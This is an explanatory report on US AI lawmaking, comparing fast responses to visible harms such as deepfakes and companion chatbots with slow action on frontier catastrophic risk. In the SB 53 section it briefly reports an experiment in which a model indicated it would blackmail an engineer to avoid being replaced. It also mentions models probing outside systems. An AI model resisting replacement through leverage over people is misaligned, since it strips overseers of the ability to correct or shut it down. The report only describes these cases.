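# Why legislatures act quickly on visible AI harms and slowly on diffuse or long-term risks

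## What is the pattern, and how can the speed of lawmaking be measured?

US state legislatures began to work seriously on artificial intelligence after 2023. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a page kept by MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for corporate clients, reports fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and about 1,200 in 2025. Congress and several foreign parliaments also took up AI in those years.

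The resulting laws cluster on certain harms. Nearly every state now prohibits intimate deepfakes, which are AI-made sexual images or videos of real people who did not consent, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists only California, New York and Illinois as having a frontier safety law. Such a law requires developers to plan for, test for or report catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The usual claim about this record is that legislatures act quickly when an AI system hurts someone the public can see, and slowly when the harm is spread thinly or lies in the future.

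### What "visible" runs together

In this claim, "visible" covers several separate properties. Strictly, a harm is visible if people outside the event can perceive it and can tell that an AI system had a part in it. It has an identifiable victim if a reporter or a committee chair can name someone, show the injury and link it to a particular product or act. Visible harms often have identifiable victims, but a viral fake of a politician is visible to millions and may injure nobody in particular. A long-term risk is a possible future harm, including a catastrophe, that has not yet happened at scale. A harm is diffuse if many people each lose a little, or lose something without being able to tell that AI caused the loss. A rule imposes a concentrated cost if it falls on a few firms, each with enough at stake to organise against it.

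Salience is how much attention voters, the press and legislators give an issue at a given time. A focusing event is a sudden, publicised harm that pushes an issue onto the legislative agenda.

| Harm | Visible? | Can anyone name a victim? | Already happened? | Spread | Who would pay for a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate deepfakes | Yes; the image is the evidence | Yes | Yes | Severe for each victim | Mainly people who make or share the images; some websites |
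| Chatbot-linked self-harm | Yes, once chat logs come out | Yes, though the cause may be in dispute | Yes | Severe for a few among many users | Chatbot companies |
| Biased hiring software | Rarely; applicants do not see how it ranks them | Seldom | Yes | Thin, over many applicants | Software vendors and the employers who use them |
| Job loss | The loss is; AI's share of it often is not | The worker, yes; the AI link, seldom | In part | Wide and uneven | Employers or taxpayers, depending on the remedy |
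| Catastrophe from a frontier model | Not in advance | Not in advance | No | Possibly whole populations | A handful of developers |

Intimate deepfakes and frontier catastrophe differ in almost every column, so comparing only those two cannot show whether legislatures act quickly because a victim can be named or because the rule costs industry little. The cases in between are more informative. Chatbot rules impose costs on particular companies, yet many states passed them. Hiring bias has already happened, so doubt about the future cannot explain why legislatures have been slow to address it.

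"Invisible" also means different things in different rows. A rejected applicant has suffered a real loss but cannot see its cause, while a catastrophe caused by frontier AI would be obvious to everyone, but only after it happened. Some entries are also debatable. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including US and Australian government websites. Those incidents did happen, though they fell far short of a catastrophe.

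Visible harms also tend to be easier to define. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them mutually exclusive, so a legislator who wants to ban biased software must first choose among them. They attribute lawmakers' difficulties with job loss to the unpredictability of future AI capabilities. Laws against visible harms can still face legal challenges. Over half the states have laws on deceptive AI-made campaign media, but federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's on free-speech grounds.

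### How a bill becomes law

After a member of Congress introduces a bill, it goes to a committee with authority over its subject. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and a vote. Most bills never leave committee. If the committee approves the bill, the leaders of the chamber decide whether to schedule it for debate and a vote. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign or veto it.

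Floor time is scarce, and bipartisan sponsorship does not guarantee it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that in mid-September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the November midterm elections as "essentially shut".

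The Senate can skip the usual debate and recorded vote through a shortcut called unanimous consent, in which a senator asks colleagues to pass a bill and it passes if nobody objects. This suits bills that no senator strongly opposes, but a single opponent can easily block the rest. Republican senators blocked the fast-tracking of two AI safety bills this way in September 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. One objection stopped a bill by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, while two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and on customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

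State legislatures follow similar steps, with a governor in place of the president, but many of them meet for only part of the year. In New Mexico, an extreme case, the regular session in even-numbered years lasts at most 30 days, and lawmakers may take up only budget and revenue bills, subjects the governor puts forward, and bills the governor vetoed after the previous session (Niparko, *AI Regulation in 2026*, 2026). Legislators there filed a bill on intimate deepfakes in 2026 but postponed it indefinitely. Texas, North Dakota, Nevada and Montana hold no regular session in even-numbered years (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, *State Technology Policy Report 2025*). If a harm makes the news in Texas just after a session closes, legislators may not vote on a response for well over a year, however vivid the harm is.

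The governor's veto is the last obstacle, and it has stopped bills on every kind of harm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier safety bill in 2024. He also vetoed the LEAD for Kids Act, a children's AI bill, according to the law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on algorithmic discrimination, unfair treatment of people by automated decision systems.

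### Four measures of speed

The time from event to bill is the number of days between a focusing event and the introduction of a bill in response. It measures how fast an issue reaches the agenda, but introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort. Brennen and colleagues suggested that the 2026 midterms might lead legislators either to pursue narrow bills as easy wins or to turn to "messaging" bills meant more for campaign speeches than for enactment. In the second case, more bills on child safety and AI would appear without necessarily passing. Analysts must also choose the starting date, which could be that of the injury, the lawsuit or the first national news story. A catastrophe that has not occurred has no starting date, so a study that relies on this measure will leave out long-term risks or have to substitute a lesser event, such as a published warning.

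The time from bill to law runs from introduction to signature. Failed bills have no end date, so an average over enacted laws alone will make a legislature look quick even if nine bills failed for each one that passed. The better method is to include failed bills and treat each as a wait that had not ended when the session did. Reintroduced bills are also hard to measure because they have two possible start dates. After Governor Newsom vetoed his frontier safety bill in 2024, California senator Scott Wiener introduced a new one, SB 53, which became law in 2025. SB 53 took months counted from its own introduction, but well over a year counted from its predecessor's. Short sessions make lawmaking look faster, because any bill that passes in a 30-day session passes quickly.

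Counting laws is simpler, and most published comparisons do it. The count shows how widely an idea has spread among the states, but it is a poor measure of how much each law changes conduct. It probably understates frontier regulation, because one large state's rules can shape how a frontier developer behaves everywhere, while covering fifty states with deepfake rules may take fifty laws. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that OpenAI described the Illinois frontier bill in roughly those terms, as a "reverse federalism" in which a few big states set the standard for the national market.

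Strictness once in force is the hardest of the four to measure and the closest to what a potential victim would care about. It depends on what a law requires, who must comply, what happens to those who do not, and whether the duties have begun. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) shows how far strictness can diverge from the number of laws passed. Of 136 state AI laws the firm had logged by November 2025, 110 put no specific duty on private companies that build or use AI. Sixty-five of the 136 dealt with deepfakes, mostly by making certain conduct by individuals a crime or grounds for a lawsuit. Another 19 bound only public bodies. The 26 laws that did place duties on private developers or users were mostly narrow, covering subjects such as health insurance reviews and chatbots.

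How quickly Colorado acted on algorithmic discrimination depends on the measure. The state was early by date of enactment, since it passed its AI Act in May 2024, before any other state had a law of its kind and without a famous victim to prompt it. Legislators then postponed the law's duties until June 2026, and in 2026 they narrowed its scope before those duties took effect. The Illinois frontier law also has a gap of years between enactment and effect, since its compulsory outside audits start in 2028, according to Engine.

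### The state counts for 2025 and 2026

The most useful running tally comes from the Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU), which publishes a full-year count each December. The center's director published a half-year count in July, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). The last column below adds later actions that other sources report.

| Subject | 2025, full year | 2026, to 1 July | After 1 July 2026 |
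|---|---|---|---|
| All AI laws | 159, in 46 states (121, in 39 states, by 1 July) | 109, in 29 states | At least 16 more in California |
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 | California added a stricter law |
| Frontier safety | 2 | None; an Illinois bill awaited signature | Illinois enacted its bill |
| Broad algorithmic discrimination | None; dozens of bills failed | Colorado cut back its 2024 law | No change reported |
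| Data centres (a separate count) | 37 | 28 | 7 more in California |

Companion chatbots, AI systems built or used for continuing emotional or social conversation, account for the sharpest rise. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them in the first half of 2026. Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in six of the states that passed one, and Republicans did in eight. Frontier safety bills advanced only in states under Democratic control. Connecticut adopted the California and New York model's protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers, but not its risk assessments and incident reports.

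Ten fewer states had passed any AI law by July 2026 than a year earlier, and Brennen suggests that federal pressure may be part of the reason. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge state AI laws, as part of a wider push for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The order exempted some subjects from its plan for preemption, including child safety and data centre infrastructure, and states were very active on both. Chatbot laws may therefore have surged partly because child safety was exempt, as well as because the harm was vivid. Part of the decline may also be due to the legislative calendar, since four states had no regular session in 2026.

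The July figures are now out of date, mainly because of California. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI evaluators and auditors, a package of 13 child online safety bills, and, on the last day of the month, 13 further AI bills. The child safety package included SB 1119, which requires companion chatbot operators to keep crisis protocols and undergo outside audits. The last batch included a ban on leaving firing and discipline decisions to AI alone, a harm with few well-known victims. Even without the other 12 child safety bills, these laws would bring NYU's total to about 125 if the Center classifies them the same way.

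Niparko attributes a much larger count for 2026 to the National Conference of State Legislatures, the legislatures' own association: 1,539 AI bills introduced and 280 enacted. That count does not extend the NYU series, because each tracker defines "AI law" differently. For 2025, MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives 144 laws from 1,208 bills, while the Consumer Federation of America, using a Vanderbilt University database, gives 219. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that concentrates on rules for private companies, found in *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) that about 9% of the bills it followed became law. Counts for a single year differ more between trackers than NYU's count changes from one year to the next. Comparing NYU's 159 laws for 2025 with the 280 for 2026 would suggest a boom, even though NYU's own half-year figures fell from 121 to 109.

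## How quickly did identifiable victims lead to AI laws?

In the best-known American cases, a publicised victim led to a bill within days or months. These bills then took most of a year or longer to become law, and one has still not passed. The only response completed within weeks was a regulator's ruling.

| Event | First formal proposal | Outcome | Time from event to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
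| Fake Biden robocall, 21 January 2024 | Regulator's proposal, about a week later | Ruling, 8 February 2024 | 18 days |
| Deepfakes of schoolgirls in Texas and New Jersey, October 2023 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, 18 June 2024 | Signed 19 May 2025; removal duty from 19 May 2026 | About 19 months, or 31 to the removal duty |
| Deepfakes of Taylor Swift, late January 2024 | DEFIANCE Act, 30 January 2024 | Senate passed it in July 2024 and January 2026; no House vote | No law after 34 months |
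| Death of Sewell Setzer, 28 February 2024; lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | California's SB 243, January 2025 | Signed 13 October 2025 | Nearly 20 months from the death, 12 from the lawsuit |

### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters there received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to stay home. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, made calls that use cloned voices illegal unless the recipient has agreed to them.

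The FCC (2024) issued a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of how an existing law applies. The commissioners agreed unanimously that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. That law dates from 1991 (Swenson, 2024) and already restricted junk calls that use artificial or prerecorded voices. The ruling took effect immediately and gave state attorneys general a new tool against callers who clone voices.

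The eighteen-day figure overstates how quickly the FCC acted, because the agency had begun work before the New Hampshire robocalls. *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, dates the FCC's inquiry into AI calls to November 2023. Twenty-six state attorneys general had sent comments to that inquiry. When the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed the ruling a week after the robocalls, she had a statute to apply, a question her staff had already framed, and allies in the states. The robocalls probably affected the ruling's timing more than its content.

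The FCC also needed no vote in Congress, so it could act quickly, but its rule was narrow. A declaratory ruling can interpret the 1991 law but cannot extend it beyond phone calls, so it does not cover the same cloned voice in a social media video.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023, classmates used AI tools to make nude images of girls at high schools in Aledo, Texas, and Westfield, New Jersey. Two of the girls, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, both 14 at the time, later campaigned for a federal law. Berry's family had struggled for months to get Snapchat to remove the images, and that experience shaped the bill that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in June 2024. The bill would create a new crime and set a deadline for websites to take images down.

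The Senate passed Cruz's bill in December 2024. Congressional leaders put it into a year-end spending package, but the package collapsed and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. According to the Congressional Record's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* entry, Cruz reintroduced the bill on 16 January 2025, the Senate passed it 28 days later, and the House followed on 28 April. President Trump signed it on 19 May, 123 days after its reintroduction and 335 days after Cruz first introduced it.

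Hardly anyone in Congress opposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Senate took the bill from its committee and passed it by unanimous consent, according to the Congressional Record. The House passed it 409 to 2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*. The bill had unusually powerful supporters as well as sympathetic victims. By 2025 Cruz chaired the Senate committee responsible for it, and the First Lady, Melania Trump, championed it. The victims alone therefore cannot explain why the second attempt moved so quickly, since they had been just as visible during the first.

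The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has two main parts. The first makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is authentic or a "digital forgery". A digital forgery is an image made or altered by computer that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. For images of adults, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is a separate offence.

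The second part applies to websites and apps that mainly carry users' content. Each must let victims request removal in writing. After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, so the 48-hour deadline did not apply until 19 May 2026.

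The Act punishes publishing an intimate deepfake or threatening to publish one, but not making one and keeping it. Its definition of a forgery excludes obviously fake images, even humiliating ones. It also does not ban the software that produces the images or give victims a right to sue.

The Act's wording also could lead a judge to conclude that platforms have no duty to remove deepfakes, although deepfakes were the reason for the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that the criminal part names both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal part names only the first. The opposite reading, which the analysis also explains, looks stronger because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC (2026) treats the duty as covering images "real or fake".

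### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act is the fastest congressional response in the table if we count only the time from the event to the bill's introduction. Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X in late January 2024, and a bipartisan group of senators introduced the bill within a week. It would give victims a right to sue, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not.

Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page from a site that tracks politicians' positions, describes the bill's terms. A person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, or asked for and received it without that person's consent. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue and could do so under a pseudonym. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence, which would close one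 of the gaps in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

In June 2024 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, criticised the bill on the Senate floor as too broad, warning that platforms making good-faith efforts to remove deepfakes could face many lawsuits. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent the following month. The House did not vote on it, and the sponsors had to reintroduce it in May 2025.

The second version of the bill had been pending for more than seven months when another scandal broke. Around the new year of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, prompted it to undress people in photographs, and sexualised images of women and some children spread across the site. The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026. This is one of the clearer examples of a focusing event speeding up Congress, because the text, the sponsors and the earlier Senate vote were in place before the scandal,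 which added only urgency.

The House did not act with the same urgency. Semblen's page shows that the bill was still waiting there on 2 December 2026, 323 days after the Senate vote. The bill had famous advocates. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) describes a November visit by Hilton, who said that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online. There is also little sign of open opposition. Semblen found eight sitting members of Congress on record in support and none against, though it found no position it could quote from the other 525.

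Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the bill in the House with Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican. Ocasio-Cortez believes it has stalled because her name is on it, according to DeFrank's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026). Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays another outlet's report that Republican leaders held the bill back to deny her a success before a possible presidential run in 2028. Neither account is conclusive, because the first comes from an interested party and the second is second-hand. Objections from AI developers are a less likely explanation, since OpenAI called the bill smart legislation in November.

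The DEFIANCE Act has passed the Senate twice without reaching a vote in the House, and House leaders have not scheduled one. Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start over if the House does not act before its December break. The delay is hard to explain if visible victims are enough to make legislatures act quickly. The victims the bill would help are identifiable, one of them is among the most famous people in the world, and the bill would cost AI companies little.

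### Companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on the companion service Character.AI. Few people outside his family knew of any connection with AI until October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and published parts of the conversations. Because legislators could not have responded before then, the lawsuit is a fairer starting date than his death. California's SB 243 was introduced about three months after the lawsuit and became law just under a year after it.

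A second death came to light while the bill was moving through the legislature. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, told Tulfo and Liu (2026, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*) that the issue hit especially close to home after Raine's death. The case may have helped the bill pass its final votes, but it cannot explain why Padilla introduced the bill seven months earlier.

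New York acted faster than California, and did so through its annual budget legislation, which legislators have to pass in some form. It enacted chatbot rules in May 2025, about seven months after the Setzer lawsuit, and they took effect that November. Companies must remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. They must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thinking and referring users to crisis services. The state's attorney general enforces the rules.

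SB 243 has the same core requirements. A chatbot must disclose that it is not human, and its operator must direct users who show signs of suicidal thinking to help. California added protections for users the operator knows to be minors, including filters on sexually explicit content and a reminder every three hours to take a break. The law also allows injured users to sue.

Both states left the main product decisions to the companies, and neither law requires age checks or testing before release. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill about the same kind of victim. The LEAD for Kids Act would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other dangers. Newsom objected that such a broad restriction might amount to a ban for minors. A year later he accepted stricter rules, including the outside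 audits in SB 1119.

By July 2026 another 14 states had passed companion chatbot laws, according to NYU's half-year count. Tulfo and Liu describe one of them, Washington's HB 2225, which requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and forbids them to generate sexually explicit or harmful content. Its sponsor, Representative Lisa Callan, said that lives were being lost and that the state could not wait for Congress. Tulfo and Liu also report that legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia had introduced 464 bills since the start of 2025, and say that lawsuits over children's deaths helped prompt them. That total includes bills on AI in health care as well as chatbots, so it overstates the response to those deaths. The industry helped draft some chatbot bills, which also made these laws easier to pass, and the federal exemption for child safety may have helped too.

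The laws closely fit the first publicised victims, children who formed attachments to a chatbot and harmed themselves, but they fit later allegations less well. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that a 20-year-old gunman had sought advice from ChatGPT before killing two people at Florida State University. The user was an adult and the people killed were not users, so a reminder that ChatGPT is a machine would have done little to protect them. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* describes similar suits, including one in which a father alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack. Google replied that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis line several times.

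Character.AI told Tulfo and Liu that it removed open-ended chat for users under 18 in 2025, before SB 243 took effect. Axios reports that the company and Google settled the Florida family's suit in January 2026. Lawsuits and bad publicity can lead a company to change its product while a bill is still in committee, which makes it harder to tell how much safety any of these laws added.

Bills that protected children sometimes still met opposition. Axios reports that the White House tried to kill Utah's HB 286, calling it "unfixable". The bill would have required AI developers to disclose both their child-protection plans and their wider safety plans, and this combination drew resistance that narrower chatbot bills mostly avoided.

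### Federal bills on children's online safety

Congress has heard about identifiable victims for years. Bereaved parents have testified, met members and brought photographs. In February 2026 an installation in Los Angeles displayed the faces of 50 children whose deaths campaigners attribute to online harm. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022, but it still has not become law. The Senate passed a version by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

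The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) began as a bill about social media. Members of both chambers of Congress have since tied chatbot rules to it, so those rules now depend on the outcome of the older and more difficult debate over KOSA.

The House finally passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on 29 June 2026, by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as the full House's first vote on the question. The package includes a version of KOSA that would set minors' accounts to the strongest privacy and safety settings by default. It would also block private messaging for children under 13, require age checks on pornographic websites and add safeguards for minors who use chatbots. House leaders used a fast procedure that bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority, which the bill cleared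 by 11 votes.

The two chambers disagree most about a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to children. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the Senate's KOSA would impose such a duty, covering harms that include eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The House bill would instead require "reasonable policies" on harms that include threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs and alcohol.

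Many supporters of the Senate bill think that change defeats the law's purpose. Much of the House list covers conduct that is already criminal, while many of the families' complaints are about products that worked as designed and made a child ill. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, said at a briefing quoted by Roll Call that the House bill would shield companies now facing lawsuits over harm to children. She fears that a weak federal standard would help a company argue in court that it had done everything the law required.

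Free-speech groups make nearly the opposite complaint. A platform that could be liable for a teenager's depression has a strong reason to hide lawful posts about depression, including helpful ones, which raises a First Amendment problem. Some groups oppose even the weaker House text. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said it would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet". In *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, McKinney (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the act a disjointed package aimed at controlling people's browsing and private messages. Her colleague Joe Mullin argued that platforms would have to collect identity documents or scan faces to identify teenage users, even though the bill does not explicitly require age verification.

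Preemption was the other obstacle, and the House conceded a lot on it. The committee had approved the package in March on a party-line vote. In June its Republican chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, agreed to let states keep or pass stricter laws, including laws with a duty of care. Pallone called the revised bill "a floor, not the ceiling". The change won enough Democratic votes for passage but did not satisfy the senators. Blumenthal had already declared the revised version "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

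The Senate Commerce Committee responded on 5 August by approving its own KOSA (Campbell, 2026, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*). It was one of four children's bills the committee advanced that day, covering addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* notes that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The committee vote is the latest reported step. In early December 2026 the two chambers still had no agreed text, and any bill not passed by both chambers will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

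Separate chatbot bills are also still pending. The GUARD Act, from Blumenthal and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age verification. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, but two months later it still had no date for a floor vote. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objects that the bill's definition of a chatbot is broad enough to cut children off from tutoring software. Another Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, relies on parental controls. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, criticises it for imposing one set of rules on every household.

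The contrast with the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 409 to 2 vote has more to do with the remedy than the victims, since a child's death is at least as moving as a child's humiliation. Anyone can check whether a website removed a particular image within 48 hours, and few people defend the image. Almost every claim that a platform's design caused a teenager's depression is disputed, and a law against such designs has to regulate how very large companies show lawful speech to millions of people. Legislators agreed that children were suffering but still had to define what companies must do about it.

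### Enforcement and court challenges

When the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests. The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, X and Snapchat, to remind them of the deadline.

Days later, the agency warned 12 smaller and less reputable companies that they could face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). The companies offered "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC accused them of giving victims no way to request removal, not of making the images, which the removal duty does not forbid. A nudify service could therefore satisfy this part of the Act and stay in business if it added a working complaint form and met the 48-hour deadline. The FTC's template for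 the letters refers to "potential violations" identified by its staff, not formal findings. The FTC does not appear to have filed a lawsuit under the Act by early December 2026, so nobody yet knows how it will treat a large platform that misses the deadline.

Courts have been much more willing to block laws against election deepfakes. In July 2024 Elon Musk reposted a parody campaign advertisement that cloned the voice of Kamala Harris, then the likely Democratic candidate for president. Governor Newsom promised to make such videos illegal, and on 17 September he signed AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI-made election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who made the parody, sued, and on 2 October a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of AB 2839.

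Mendez held that AB 2839 punished political speech because of its content, and that California had less restrictive ways to protect elections, such as answering false videos with true information. The law allowed parody only with a label so large that it could fill the screen of a video like Kohls's. In August 2025 he ruled against AB 2839 on free-speech grounds and against AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post.

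Laws against nonconsensual intimate images have fared better in court than laws against election deepfakes, which restrict political speech, the kind American courts protect most strongly. According to the Congressional Research Service, six state supreme courts have upheld bans on publishing real intimate images without consent, most of them under the strictest constitutional test. Those bans protect an identifiable person's privacy, require proof of the publisher's state of mind and exempt matters of public concern. The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act copies most of these features.

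The Act's removal duty is more open to legal challenge than its criminal provisions. Critics argue that a platform facing a 48-hour deadline will delete lawful images to be safe. The Act gives the person who posted an image no way to contest a removal made in good faith. It also does not specify how the duty fits with Section 230. Congress, unlike California, can limit Section 230, but the Congressional Research Service says a platform might argue that Congress did not do so in this Act.

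## What happened to bills on catastrophic risk?

Supporters of frontier safety bills have had no witness like Elliston Berry or Megan Garcia, because the catastrophes they want to prevent have not happened. California's legislature still passed such a bill in August 2024, about a year before it passed its law on companion chatbots, but Governor Newsom vetoed the frontier safety bill. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted weaker versions, while Congress passed no frontier safety law before the November 2026 election.

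### SB 1047 and its veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. Bustamante, in a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, writes that the state Senate first passed it by 32 votes to 1. In August Wiener amended it on industry advice, dropping a planned regulatory division and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9, less than seven months after the bill was introduced.

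The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived by AGORA, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", including mass casualties from a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

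Outside auditors would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, including events that only raised the risk of disaster, such as the theft of a model. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

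The bill based its largest penalties on the cost of the computing used to train the model. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent danger to the public, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of that cost, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

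In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, so the law could give the public false confidence. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He still agreed with Wiener that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and said that any rules should rest on empirical evidence.

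In the same message, Newsom mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks posed by AI" in the previous 30 days. Within a month, the same governor had signed bills on known AI harms and vetoed the bill on a possible catastrophe, which is about as direct as the evidence for the usual claim gets. But SB 1047 would also have imposed much heavier duties on a few large companies, and Newsom opened his message by pointing out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. We can't tell from the veto alone whether he objected more to the uncertainty of the harm or to the burden of the remedy.

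### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of Wiener's next bill, quotes the report at length.

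The report advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. It also argued for transparency, because developers know the most about what their models can do. The experts wanted AI companies to disclose their risk assessments early, unlike the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes cancer. They also recommended a system for reporting incidents and warned against using a single threshold to decide which models a law covers.

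The committee's staff had no victims to cite, so they cited experiments. In one, researchers altered a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. In another, a model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer after receiving information that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer was having an affair. The staff conceded that experts disagree considerably about the risk of rogue AI, partly because there is still little evidence. They also quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review, which describes an "evidence dilemma" for legislators in which early rules may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may make it too late to prevent the harm.

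SB 53 replaced most of SB 1047's duties with disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law sets no safety standard of its own. According to the staff analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so a company with a minimal framework could still comply.

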